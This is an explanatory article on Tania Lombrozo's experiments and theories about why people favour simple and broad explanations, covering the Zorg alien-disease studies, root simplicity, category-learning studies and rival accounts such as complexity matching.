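# Tania Lombrozo on why people prefer simple and broad explanations

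## The alien-disease experiments on simplicity and probability

Tania Lombrozo is a professor of psychology at Princeton University who studies how people explain things and how the explanations they like affect what they believe. She earned her doctorate at Harvard in 2006 and taught at Berkeley until 2018, according to her profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. In October 2026 Hachette published *Why We Ask Why*, her book on the subject for general readers.

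In her early experiments, Lombrozo studied what makes one explanation better than another. Philosophers had argued over this question for centuries, but psychologists had seldom tested it directly. Usually several explanations fit the facts. In *What makes an explanation ring true even when it's not?*, an interview with Lombrozo, Milkman (2026) gives the example of someone with blurry vision and an upset stomach. This person might be short of sleep and also have a stomach bug, or a single illness might account for both symptoms.

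One way to choose between explanations is to work out which is more probable, but the probabilities are rarely given. Another is to compare their *explanatory virtues*, which are features, such as simplicity or breadth (how many of the observations an explanation accounts for), that make people judge an explanation better. Philosophers call it *inference to the best explanation* when someone concludes that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals.

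That kind of inference needs some defence, since a neat explanation can be false. Isaac Newton defended simplicity by saying that nature "is pleased with simplicity". Statisticians give a less metaphysical reason, which is that a complicated hypothesis can fit accidents in the data and then predict new data badly. On both accounts, simpler explanations tend to be more probable. Checking people's judgments against that claim requires a few terms from probability theory.

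The *base rate* of a disease is how common it is in the population, before anyone has observed a symptom. The *prior* is the probability of an explanation before the evidence comes in, the *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, and the *posterior* is the probability of the explanation after the evidence. Bayes' rule connects them. For one disease against two, it reads:

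P(one | symptoms) / P(two | symptoms) = [P(one) / P(two)] × [P(symptoms | one) / P(symptoms | two)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) point out in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* that people are often unsure of these numbers, and that combining them is hard even for someone who has them.

### Cheryl's symptoms

Psychologists had already reported that people like simple explanations. In 1993 Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who has felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. The simple explanation was that Cheryl is pregnant, and the complex one was that she has mononucleosis, has stopped exercising and has a virus. Participants rated the pregnancy explanation as both better and more probable.

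Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that Read and Marcus-Newhall's participants may not have cared about simplicity at all. Suppose that each of the four conditions has an independent one-in-ten chance. The three together then have a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the pregnancy is a hundred times more probable. Even if pregnancy were a good deal rarer than any one of the other conditions, it could still be more probable than all three together. Read and Marcus-Newhall had collected people's estimates for the individual conditions while testing something else. When Lombrozo multiplied these out, the complex explanation was less probable in every one of their stories, so anyone judging purely by probability would have given the same answers.

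To separate the effect of simplicity from that of probability, an experimenter has to supply the probabilities. Lagnado had done this in a 1994 master's thesis, asking people to choose between one disease and two, and found that they chose whichever explanation was more probable. But the participants were 20 graduate students in computer science, and they could probably tell what the study was about, because each saw the same problem several times with different probabilities and Lagnado told them how probable it was that a patient had both diseases.

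### One disease or two

Lombrozo set the experiments on a planet called Zorg so that participants would have no prior beliefs about the diseases. An alien, Treda, has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. Participants picked the most "satisfying" explanation from a list of every disease and every pair of diseases. Lombrozo avoided asking for the "most likely" explanation so as not to tell them which standard to apply.

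In these experiments, an explanation is simpler if it cites fewer causes. Lombrozo later refined this measure in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, counting only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained.

Experiment 1 had 48 students in two conditions. In one, they had no information about how common the diseases were, and 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. In the other, two diseases could each explain both symptoms, but one was more common (73 of 750 aliens had it, compared with 50 for the other), and 92% chose the more common one. So people like both simple explanations and probable ones. Of those who chose the single disease in the first condition, 17% mentioned simplicity and 39% said that one disease was enough to explain everything, but another 39% argued that it was more probable. They may well have been right, because having one disease is more probable than having two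 if all three are about equally common. Experiment 1 is therefore open to the same complaint as the Cheryl study.

Experiment 2 closed that gap by giving the base rates. Lombrozo showed each of 144 students one of eight sets of figures, with 18 students per set. In every set, Tritchet's syndrome affected 50 of the 750 aliens. The other two diseases ranged from rare to very common across the sets.

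At the far end of the range, 610 of the 750 aliens have one of the single-symptom diseases and 620 have the other. If the two diseases are independent, the share of aliens with both is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 67%, which is 504 aliens. Fifty have Tritchet's syndrome, the simple explanation. Since every disease always produces its symptoms, both likelihoods equal 1 and cancel out in Bayes' rule. The odds of the simple explanation relative to the two-disease explanation are therefore 50 to 504, or about 1:10.

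Overall, 71% of the students chose the simpler explanation anyway. The share fell as the odds worsened, so they were taking the odds into account, but 39% still chose it at 1:10.

Poor arithmetic doesn't straightforwardly explain these choices. The students also did a problem that required multiplying two probabilities, and 69% got it right. Those who got it right were barely more likely to choose the two diseases than those who got it wrong. About half of all the students cited probability to justify their choice. This proportion hardly changed from one set of base rates to another, although the explanation they used probability to defend did change.

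### From choices to a prior

Lombrozo measured the strength of the preference for simple explanations on the same scale as the base rates. She fitted a curve in which the log odds of choosing the simple explanation equal a constant plus a slope times the log of the odds that the base rates imply. If the percentage of people choosing the simple explanation matched its true posterior probability, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1. A slope below 1 would mean that people give the base rates too little weight. A slope of 1 with a constant above 0 would mean that they weigh the base rates properly but start with a bias towards the simple explanation.

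The constant was about 1.3 in favour of the simple explanation. That is a factor of e^1.3, a bit under 4, which Lombrozo rounds to 4:1. As a probability, it is a prior of 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 86%. "Prior" here means a student's confidence in the simple explanation before reading the base rates, which Lombrozo treats as evidence. In a problem about disease, the base rates would ordinarily supply the prior.

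One group saw odds of 1:2, meaning that the base rates made two diseases twice as probable as one. Multiplying these odds by a bias of 4:1 gives 2:1 in favour of the single disease, or 67%, and 67% of the students in that group chose it. The table shows the same calculation for five of the eight sets.

| Aliens with each single-symptom disease | Expected to have both | Odds, one disease to two | Simple choices with no bias | Simple choices with a 4:1 bias | Simple choices observed |
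|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 3 | 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 195 and 214 | 56 | 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 250 and 220 | 73 | 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 268 and 280 | 100 | 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 610 and 620 | 504 | 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

The exact match at 1:2 is partly luck. Elsewhere the 4:1 rule misses by 4 to 12 points, about what we should expect when each student accounts for nearly six points. In every row except the first, where the two explanations hardly differ, the rule fits the data far better than assuming no bias.

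Reading a group's percentages as a prior assumes that people choose explanations in proportion to their probability, so that someone who thinks the single disease 67% probable picks it 67% of the time. Many people would not do this. A student who calculated correctly and always took the better bet would choose two diseases every time at 1:2. A group of such students would switch abruptly at even odds, but Lombrozo found a gradual change. That gradual change could also come from students with different personal thresholds, some giving up on the simple explanation at 2:3 and others holding out past 1:10. Because each student answered only once, it is impossible to tell from the choices whether students were matching probabilities or using different thresholds. The 4:1 figure describes the group well, but individuals may not hold such a prior. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation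 Evaluations*, a later set of studies, found no bias towards simplicity when people estimated priors directly.

The estimate of the slope is also imprecise. *Simplicity in Explanation* (Lombrozo and Rutstein, 2004), an earlier conference version of the work, compared two hypotheses. If people convert simplicity into probability, the slope should be 1. If they value simplicity separately and trade it off against probability, the slope could take any value. The 2007 slope was 0.795 with a standard error of 0.217, which is compatible with 1 but also with 0.5.

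The students could also defend their choices by denying that the diseases are independent. If having one disease protects an alien against the other, fewer aliens have both than the multiplication suggests, and the simple explanation is relatively more likely. In the 2004 paper, 80% of people thought that having one disease makes a person less likely to have another with similar symptoms. So Lombrozo and Rutstein built an identical problem about books, where 80% thought that someone who has read one book is more likely to have read another on a similar topic. At odds of 2:3, 46% chose the simple explanation in both problems. With 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but there is no sign that beliefs about dependence explain the students' choices.

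The statisticians' argument for simplicity concerns the *kinds* of cause that a theory posits. Treda's doctor already knows that all three diseases exist on Zorg and only has to decide which of them Treda has. Lombrozo notes that it is unclear whether the argument also supports a preference for simpler diagnoses, and it is hard to see what it would add in this experiment, where participants could see the base rates.

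### Misremembering how common a disease is

Giving people numbers can lead them to treat the task as a mathematics problem, so in Experiment 3 Lombrozo showed 108 students how common each disease was instead. For each disease, the students saw 75 aliens over ten screens, each shown for two seconds. A sign such as a red dot on the forehead marked the sick aliens. The students then explained Treda's symptoms and estimated how common each disease was.

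The choices were much the same as before. Overall, 63% preferred the single disease, and 41% still did at odds of 1:10. The implied prior was somewhat weaker, at 68%, and the slope was 0.62, so this time the students did give the frequencies too little weight.

At odds of 1:2, students who had chosen the simple explanation estimated the frequency of its disease at 19% on average, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated it at 8%. The true figure was just under 7%. At 1:10 the estimates were 29% and 10%. The guesses varied so widely that this difference was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference was significant when Lombrozo analysed the two conditions together. Estimates for the other two diseases did not differ in this way, so the people who chose the simple explanation were not just bad at judging frequencies.

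Lombrozo concludes that students' choice of explanation distorted their memory. But the miscount may have come first, since a student who happened to overcount the aliens with the single disease would have had good reason to choose it. At 1:2, this could justify the choice, because the overestimate of 19% is higher than the 13% joint probability of the other two diseases, whose frequencies were about 36% and 37%. Lombrozo replies that chance overcounting should have appeared in every condition, but it appeared only where the simple explanation was improbable. This reply is weaker than it seems because it depends almost entirely on the 9:10 group. At 15:1, only one of 27 students chose two diseases, which left almost nobody to compare with. At 1:10, however, no plausible miscount would justify the choice, because 29% is far below the 67% of aliens who would have both diseases. Lombrozo's reading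 is more likely, but establishing it would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to an explanation.

### When the preference goes away

In Experiment 4, Lombrozo gave the questionnaire to 48 new students at odds of 2:3, with one small change in each condition. In the first condition, she added a paragraph stating how many aliens had each pair of diseases. About 73 had the two that together explain Treda's symptoms, so students no longer had to multiply and could simply compare 73 with the 50 aliens who had the single disease that explains them. The share choosing the simple explanation dropped to 17%, from 61% at the same odds in Experiment 2.

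The second condition tested whether the extra figures had merely hinted that the experimenter wanted an answer about probability. Students saw the original base rates without the joint figures, but Lombrozo asked them for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. Even when asked directly about probability, 46% chose the single disease, which is not reliably different from 61% and is well above 17%.

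So people still prefer the simple explanation when they are asked about truth. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo later found much the same with 233 adults who rated each explanation on a 100-point scale with no base rates given. The simple explanation led by about 37 points for satisfaction and 35 for probability. In Experiment 4, stating the relevant probability removed most of the preference. Lombrozo interprets this to mean that people rely on simplicity when the comparison requires a joint probability they do not have. Ability also matters somewhat. Among the students who had to name the most likely explanation, those who chose the single disease were more likely to have got the multiplication problem wrong.

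*Occam's Rattle* (Bonawitz and Lombrozo, 2012) examined the question with children aged about four to six. They used a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip dropped into the toy turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. Each child helped count the chips into a container, always one blue chip and equal numbers of red and green. The experimenter poured the chips into an opaque bag and knocked the bag over as if by accident, and the light and fan came on together. The experimenter then said that "one or two chips" might have fallen into the toy and asked what the child thought they were.

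When a blue chip and a red-green pair were equally probable, eight of 16 children said a blue chip and only one said a red and a green. Most of the others named some other combination. When the pair was six times as probable as the blue chip, ten said a red and a green, but five still said a blue chip. Like the students in the Zorg experiments, the children responded to the probabilities but also leaned towards the single cause. A second experiment, in which a mechanical claw drew the chips and their colours no longer matched the parts of the toy, gave similar results.

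Adults who played the same game did not share the children's preference for the blue chip. At supposedly even odds (1:1), six of 16 named the blue chip and ten named the red-green pair. At 1:6, one named the blue chip and 15 did not. To avoid exaggerating the preference for simplicity, Bonawitz and Lombrozo had included every outcome with a blue chip in the simple explanation's probability, even if a red or green chip fell in too. By their formulas, a blue chip *alone* was only a third as probable as a red-green pair at 1:1, and an eighteenth as probable at 1:6. The adults who named the pair were therefore making the better bet throughout, and the children's preference for the blue chip was stronger than the label "1:1" suggests.

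Adults favoured the simple explanation on Zorg but not here. The groups were small, and the adults may have been wary because they knew the game was meant for young children. But Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that adults could work out the relative probabilities in this task and so didn't need simplicity as a guide. They also suggest that the gap between adults and children reflects expertise more than age. This fits Experiment 4 well. Someone who has counted 18 red chips, 18 green ones and one blue one into a container can see without multiplying that blue is much less likely than red or green. The students who read that 73 aliens had both diseases could also judge the probabilities with little or no calculation.

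## Lombrozo's account of simple and broad explanations

The alien-disease experiments measured how people choose between explanations that someone else supplies. In her 2016 review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo argues that people favour simple and broad explanations, and that the act of explaining strengthens both preferences. Someone who asks why a thing happened will look harder for a single cause or a wide pattern than someone who describes it. This helps when such a cause or pattern exists but can mislead people when it doesn't.

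The claim is meant to explain why people learn by explaining things to themselves, even though doing so gives them no new information. In one study that Lombrozo reviews, eighth-grade students who explained a text about the circulatory system to themselves as they studied it did better on a later test than students who read it twice. Their explanations were often wrong, so they can't have benefited only from finding the right answers. Lombrozo proposes that people who try to explain something start judging hypotheses by their standards for good explanations, and so look for simple causes and broad patterns that they might otherwise miss.

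Another study in the review tested this for simplicity. Children aged four to six saw two events that could have one common cause or two separate ones. The experimenters asked half of the children to explain the events and the other half only to report them. Among the five-year-olds, those asked to explain were more likely to make inferences that fitted the common cause. But the four-year-olds answered at chance, and the six-year-olds favoured the common cause whether or not they were asked to explain. Lombrozo suggests that the task was too hard for the youngest children and that the oldest may have been explaining to themselves anyway. Both suggestions are plausible, but an effect in one of three age groups is weak support by itself.

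### Counting the causes left unexplained

In her early experiments, Lombrozo counted the causes an explanation cites to measure its simplicity. The review uses depression to show why this may be the wrong count. Suppose a patient is losing weight and feels tired. One possible explanation is that the patient has a reduced appetite and insomnia, which arose separately. Another is that depression caused the reduced appetite and insomnia, which then caused the symptoms.

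*Node simplicity* is the total number of causes an explanation cites. The explanation without depression is simpler by this measure because it cites two causes instead of three. *Root simplicity* is the number of causes an explanation leaves unexplained. The explanation with depression is simpler by this measure because it leaves only the depression unexplained, while the other leaves both the appetite and the insomnia unexplained. The 2007 experiments could not distinguish between the two measures because a single disease was simpler on both.

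M Pacer and Lombrozo separated them in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017). They used the planet Zorg again, but Treda now has two symptoms that appear only in aliens with both Morad's disease and Tritchet's disease. An alien can develop these diseases independently, or can first develop Hummel's disease, which causes both. Participants could say that Hummel's disease had caused the other two, or that Treda did not have Hummel's disease and had developed the other two independently. The second explanation had to rule out Hummel's disease because it would otherwise also be true of every alien with all three diseases, and so could never be less probable than the first.

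Other participants learned about a simple chain, in which Hummel's disease is one way to get Tritchet's disease and Tritchet's disease alone causes the symptoms. Adding Hummel's disease to this explanation raises the number of causes from one to two but still leaves one cause unexplained. Anyone who wants to cite as few causes as possible should therefore leave out Hummel's disease in both versions. In Experiment 1, 83% of people included it when it accounted for two other diseases, compared with 44% when it accounted for one. These figures come from only 36 people, because about half of the original 68 failed checks on whether they had read the instructions properly.

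Participants in Experiment 1 weren't told how common the diseases were. They might have assumed that Morad's and Tritchet's diseases rarely occur together unless something causes both, which would give them a good probabilistic reason to include Hummel's disease. In Experiment 2, which had 291 participants after the same kind of checks, Pacer and Lombrozo showed each person 120 aliens, ten at a time for 3.5 seconds, with coloured boxes marking each alien's diseases. Eighteen aliens always had all three diseases. The number with Morad's and Tritchet's but not Hummel's ranged from 54 to 6, so the odds ran from 3:1 against the root-simpler explanation to 3:1 in its favour.

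When the frequencies favored the other explanation 2:1, 69% of people chose the root-simpler one, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen in proportion to the frequencies. In the chain version, choices followed the frequencies, with no bias toward either explanation. The 2007 study's method converts the preference for the root-simpler explanation into a prior of about 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.76).

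As in 2007, this figure describes the group and may not describe any individual. The slope was only about 0.5, so people gave the frequencies roughly half the weight they deserved. The excess of simple choices appeared only when the frequencies did not favour the simple explanation. When the odds favoured it 3:1, someone who really had a prior of 0.69 and weighed the frequencies properly would be 87% confident in it, rather than 75%. Pacer and Lombrozo found no reliable increase at those odds, although with 27 people they could easily have missed one.

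Participants also rarely said they preferred simplicity. Only 25 people in Experiment 2 mentioned it when justifying their choice, and 22 of them had chosen the explanation that cited fewer causes. So the everyday word "simple" seems closer to node simplicity, even though people's choices follow root simplicity. Pacer and Lombrozo accept that the word may mean something else to their participants, but they keep it because root simplicity resembles older ideas in science, such as Einstein's wish to cover the most facts with the fewest axioms.

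### Explaining first, remembering second

The 2007 experiments left unclear whether choosing a simple explanation distorts memory or the miscounting comes first. Experiment 3 in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* tested this with 168 people by varying the order of the tasks. Half chose an explanation and then estimated how many aliens had each combination of diseases. The other half made their estimates before hearing about Treda. An unrelated question about why someone called Pat was sneezing kept the delay the same for everyone.

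The order made a difference when the frequencies did not favour the root-simpler explanation, which it would not have done if the miscounting always came first. People who chose that explanation overstated the evidence for it more than other people did, and this gap was wider among those who had explained first, by about 27 aliens out of 120 at even odds and about 13 at odds of 3:1 against. When the frequencies supported the simple explanation, order had no detectable effect.

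The evidence that committing to an explanation changes what people remember is much stronger here than in the 2007 study. It isn't decisive, because participants chose their own explanations and only the order of choosing and estimating was random. At even odds, there was a hint of the gap among people who estimated first, so memory may also influence which explanation people choose.

In Experiment 4, Pacer and Lombrozo tested why people might want few root causes. They kept the odds at 2:1 against the root-simpler explanation but varied how reliably Hummel's disease led to the other two diseases. When the link was strongest, 18 of the 19 aliens with Hummel's disease had both of the others. When it was weakest, 18 of 39 did, a proportion hardly higher than among aliens without Hummel's disease. The stronger the link, the more people chose the explanation that included Hummel's disease, though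 just over half chose it even when the link was weakest.

Pacer and Lombrozo think that people favour few, strong root causes because knowing them is useful. A docter who learns that a patient is depressed can predict both the insomnia and the poor appetite, and may be able to relieve both by treating the depression. Probability can't explain the result, since the odds for Treda never changed. But nobody in the experiment had to make predictions or treat anyone. People who judged Hummel's disease by how reliably it produces the other two, and forgot how few aliens have it, would have made the same choices.

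### Glorps and drents

Most of Lombrozo's evidence about breadth, the number of observations an explanation covers, comes from experiments in which people learn to sort objects into categories. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people eight robots, four labelled "glorps" and four labelled "drents". The obvious rule, that glorps have square bodies and drents have round ones, fitted only six of the eight. A subtler rule fitted all eight, because although every robot's feet had a different shape, the glorps' feet were pointy at the bottom and the drents' were flat.

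Some participants had to explain why a robot might be a glorp or a drent, without learning whether their explanation was right. Others did a different task with the same robots. Afterwards, everyone said how they thought the two categories differed.

| What the comparison group did | Explainers who found the foot rule | Comparison group who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Described each robot | 26 of 75 (35%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |
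| Thought aloud | 48 of 120 (40%) | 16 of 120 (13%) |
| Studied the robots freely | 17 of 60 (28%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |

Most explainers still missed the rule, but they found it two to four times as often as the others. The people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, so the explainers weren't just paying more attention to feet. A hint in the question doesn't seem to account for the difference either. In the second and third experiments, Williams and Lombrozo told everyone they would later have to categorise robots. In the third, explainers were no more likely than the others to believe that a single feature separated the categories.

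The experiment with thinking aloud also varied which robots people talked about. Among those who thought aloud, eight of 60 found the foot rule whether they talked about robots that fitted the body rule or about the two exceptions, so looking at the exceptions was not enough. Explainers did better in both cases, with 22 of 60 finding the rule when they explained robots that fitted the body rule and 26 of 60 when they explained the exceptions.

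Explaining might help people think of the right rule, or recognise it once they have thought of it. A later conference paper, *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning*, measured these two effects separately and found that explaining helps people think of the right rule.

Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues, in *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood* (2017), ran a similar test with five-year-olds. Some blocks with coloured Lego pieces on them made a machine play music, and others did not. One colour difference predicted the result for all eight blocks, and another predicted it for only six. Children who had to explain each result were more likely to rely on the colour difference that held for all eight than children who only reported whether the music had played.

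In another of their experiments, the pattern that fitted six blocks was about size and agreed with what children already believed about how such machines work. This time, the explainers were *more* likely to rely on that pattern, even though it fitted fewer blocks than the other. Walker and colleagues argue that a hypothesis in line with prior knowledge is broad too, because it also covers what the child has seen in the past. This is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because a preference for either pattern could then count as a preference for the broader one.

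### When no pattern holds

If explaining makes people look for patterns, it should do harm when the patterns are unreliable. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this prediction in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013). In their first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez", over as many as 15 rounds. Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone who memorised the ten colours could sort them perfectly. The categories also followed a pattern, with one suited to cold climates and the other to hot ones. For half of the participants, this pattern always held. For the rest, it failed for two vehicles in every round, and not always the same two.

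When the pattern had exceptions, people who explained each vehicle's category learned more slowly than people who thought aloud. Of the explainers, 52% never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned more about climate features and less about colours.

In a second experiment, 164 participants had to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted the answer, either perfectly or with two exceptions. Names and faces were always reliable. When the patterns had exceptions, participants who explained each individual's behaviour while learning made more errors than those who expected to explain it later. The extra errors were mostly about the individuals who broke the pattern, and they persisted into the fifth and last round.

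The benefits of explaining were less clear than the harm. According to the 2016 review, explainers tended to learn faster and make fewer errors when the pattern was reliable, but neither difference was statistically significant in the original experiments. The evidence that explaining helps people find broad patterns comes more from the experiments with glorps and drents.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), including Lombrozo, tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes language models do worse on six tasks where deliberation makes people do worse. They report that it lowered the models' performance on three kinds of task, including learning categories with exceptions. They tested models available in 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

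### Is breadth only probability?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that people care about breadth itself. For example, people think that pregnancy explains Cheryl's tiredness, weight gain and upset stomach better than a stomach virus does. But a virus accounts only for the upset stomach, so the tiredness and weight gain would need another cause. Unless pregnancy is very rare, it is the more probable explanation. Lombrozo concedes that much of the evidence is open to this objection, and that it remains unclear whether the preference for broad explanations is anything more than good probabilistic reasoning.

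Two studies in the review suggest that the preference for broad explanations reflects more than judgments of probability. In one, people who considered everything a belief could explain came to value it more, but did not think it comparably more probable. This support is only indirect, because the researchers asked how important and meaningful the belief was, not how well it explained anything. In the other, more direct study, participants knew for certain that a patient had a particular disease, but still rated the disease a better explanation when it accounted for three symptoms than when it accounted for one. Probability can't explain this difference, since the disease was certain either way.

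Lombrozo thinks the strongest evidence may come from the experiments on explaining. The experiment with glorps and drents doesn't settle the matter, since a rule that fits all eight robots is also better supported than one that fits six. The vehicle experiment is harder for a sceptic to account for, because explainers held on to a pattern that kept failing. Even so, they may not have wanted breadth alone. Colour sorted all ten vehicles and climate only eight, but using colour meant memorising ten separate facts. The explainers were drawn to a single rule that covered most of the cases, combining simplicity and breadth.

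Although people often prefer broad explanations, they tend to favour those with narrower *latent scope*, meaning those that make fewer predictions nobody has checked yet. Suppose a patient has either Vellereum, which always causes abnormal levels of alanine in the blood, or Pythium, which always causes abnormal levels of both alanine and valine. The diseases are equally common, the patient's alanine is abnormal, and the valine result hasn't come back yet. The two diseases are equally probable, because both predict the only known result. Yet people tend to favour Vellereum, and researchers have found the same preference in children.

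Lombrozo finds some support for one proposal, which is that people guess the missing result. Abnormal valine is rare, so they assume that this patient's valine is normal, and then treat the guess as evidence against Pythium. This is a mistake because the rate for people in general doesn't apply to a patient who has an even chance of having a disease that always makes valine abnormal. If this is right, an unchecked prediction should bother people only when the predicted result is unusual.

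In *Tania Lombrozo on What Explanations Are*, a podcast interview, the physicist Sean Carroll objected that scientists are supposed to love explanations that make untested predictions, because they can test them. Lombrozo agreed that the psychological result is "very puzzling".

### What the preferences are for

Lombrozo told Carroll that she is "really skeptical" of Newton's defence of simplicity, which was that nature itself is simple. She proposes instead that preferring simple explanations works as a search strategy. People who insist on a simple pattern look harder and may discover whatever structure is there, even if it isn't simple. The people who explained glorps and drents fit this description well, while those who explained the vehicles kept searching for too long.

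The review also discusses a possible defence of the preferences, which is that they help people reach the truth. Bayes' rule minimises a person's average inaccuracy over the long run, but someone may care more about being mostly right soon. In simulations, a rule that takes account of how well hypotheses explain the evidence can do better than Bayes' rule by that standard. People's own preferences may not work like the rules in the simulations, and Lombrozo leaves open when it is rational to rely on those preferences.

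In *Explanation and Abductive Inference* (2012), a handbook chapter, Lombrozo considers what function the pleasure of a good explanation might serve. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had compared this pleasure to orgasm. On this view, *satisfaction*, which is how good an explanation feels to the person judging it, evolved to motivate people to build theories about the world, which help them predict and change events. People needn't have these goals in mind when they ask why something happened. Lombrozo also allows that some preferences may have no function, and that the preference for simplicity could be a side effect of limited working memory.

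Lombrozo described to Carroll an experiment that shows how an explanation can help people make predictions. Participants learned that museum visitors who had seen the portrait gallery were more likely to leave a donation. Some also learned a possible reason, that being surrounded by faces makes people more concerned about their reputation. Knowing this mechanism made participants more willing to agree that the gallery had *caused* a donation, but it had a larger effect on whether they accepted the gallery as the *explanation*. Lombrozo thinks this is because people want explanations they can apply to new cases. Someone who knows the mechanism, and not just the correlation, can predict that a sculpture garden will also encourage donations if the sculptures have faces, but not if they are abstract.

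Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) review more direct evidence in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*. People are more curious about the answer to a "why" question when they expect to learn something useful from it, and they are more satisfied by explanations that seem to support useful learning. On this account, satisfaction steers people towards explanations that will help them later. But satisfaction depends on how useful an explanation seems, and Lombrozo and Liquin note that people's impressions of usefulness are imperfect. Riddles, which Lombrozo calls "the candy of the system", are a harmless example. People badly want to know the answer and enjoy hearing it, although it teaches them next to nothing.

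## Rival accounts of why simple explanations appeal

Lombrozo thinks people favour explanations with few root causes because such explanations are useful to know. Other psychologists have attributed this preference to rules of thumb about probability, a general liking for efficiency, or the ease of taking in a short explanation. Some have found that people often prefer complex explanations when they read about real events.

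### Simplicity as one of two cues

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, accept Lombrozo's idea that people use simplicity to guess the prior, and add that people use complexity to guess the likelihood. In their example, a plane crashed because either the landing system failed or the wings and engine both failed. If each part has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the double failure has a one-in-a-million chance. Both explanations fully account for the crash, so the landing system failure is a thousand times more probable.

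Now suppose that black smoke came from the engine before the crash. Say that smoke and a crash together have a 1-in-10,000 chance if the landing system failed, but are certain if the wings and engine did. The posterior odds of the simple explanation become:

1,000/1 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

People seldom have numbers for an explanation's prior probability or its fit to the evidence. Johnson and colleagues propose that people start by favouring simple explanations, treating simplicity as a sign of a higher prior, and then adjust towards complex ones, treating complexity as a sign of better fit. The size of the adjustment depends on the kind of problem.

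To test this, they described elves with two symptoms that could come from one disease or from two. Some participants judged whether a random elf was more likely to have the one disease or the other two, and leaned towards the one disease by 2.2 points on a scale running five points each way. Others judged whether an elf with the one disease or an elf with the other two was more likely to develop both symptoms, and leaned towards the elf with two diseases by 1.4 points.

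Two diseases don't necessarily fit the symptoms better than one. If every disease produces each of its symptoms half the time, independently, then one disease that causes both symptoms produces them together a quarter of the time, and so do two diseases that cause one each. If the symptoms of a single disease tend to occur together, the single disease fits better. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found in 2022 that people don't always take complexity as a sign of good fit. Contrary to the elf result, their participants put the chance of both symptoms at 81% given one disease and 66% given two. In a follow-up they reproduced both findings and traced the difference partly to what the wording implied about whether symptoms occur together.

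The theory does better with its prediction that the preference for simplicity weakens when causes are unreliable. In Lombrozo's experiments a disease always causes its symptoms, so the likelihood is certain and people don't need complexity as a cue to it. Johnson and colleagues gave 66 people Treda's case in that form, and also with diseases that cause their symptoms only 90%, 80% or 70% of the time. They lowered the single disease's figure so that the two explanations still fitted about equally well. The lean towards the single disease was 3.8 points out of five when diseases always caused their symptoms, and between 2.5 and 3.0 when they didn't. Causes in ordinary life are mostly unreliable, so the 2007 design probably makes the preference look stronger than it usually is, though the preference was large in every version.

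In a larger experiment, people also favoured single causes more for physical events, such as odd patterns in ultraviolet waves, than for social ones, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team. This fits a common belief that social events have many causes. But when people judged the prior and the fit separately for the social cases, they had no preference about the prior and thought the complex explanation fitted better. Together, these judgements should have made them favour the complex explanation overall, yet they favoured the simple one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the exact percentages in the larger experiment discouraged people from using complexity as a cue. Another possibility is that something besides these two cues makes simple explanations attractive.

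### When people prefer more causes

In 2017 psychologists collected 24 explanations about history, public health, law and social policy from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain answers to hard questions. Each of 235 people rated one explanation on 21 scales. Explanations that people rated as more complex also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.49), and the number of root causes predicted quality even better (0.64).

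The better explanations were also longer, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 90 people and six questions. One question was why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. One answer was that rural families and ethnic minorities had exemptions. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. A third combined the two answers. Across the six questions, 75 of the 90 participants gave the combined answers a higher average rating than the separate ones.

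A combined answer can't be more probable than either of its parts, so these readers were not rating the chance that every cause in it was real. The researchers suggest that readers took the causes as true and asked whether they were enough to make the outcome seem inevitable. Diagnosing Treda is a different task, because a disease may or may not be present and one explanation competes with another. The combined answers also contained more detail, which readers may have liked for its own sake. The Reddit findings limit how far Lombrozo's Zorg findings can be generalised, but they don't contradict them.

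Lim and Oppenheimer, in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, try to reconcile the two sets of results. They propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event, so people should want a simpler explanation for two symptoms in one alien than for the growth of a national population. In an earlier dissertation, *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?* (2018), Lim reports support for the same idea from people who predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, wrote explanations themselves, and rated other people's.

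Matching an explanation's complexity to the event's often leads to the same answer as judging by probability. Someone who believes that complicated events usually have many causes should give complex explanations of them a higher prior, as Johnson and colleagues would expect. A better test would use an event that looks complicated but that participants know has a single cause. If they still preferred a complicated explanation, probability could not easily account for it.

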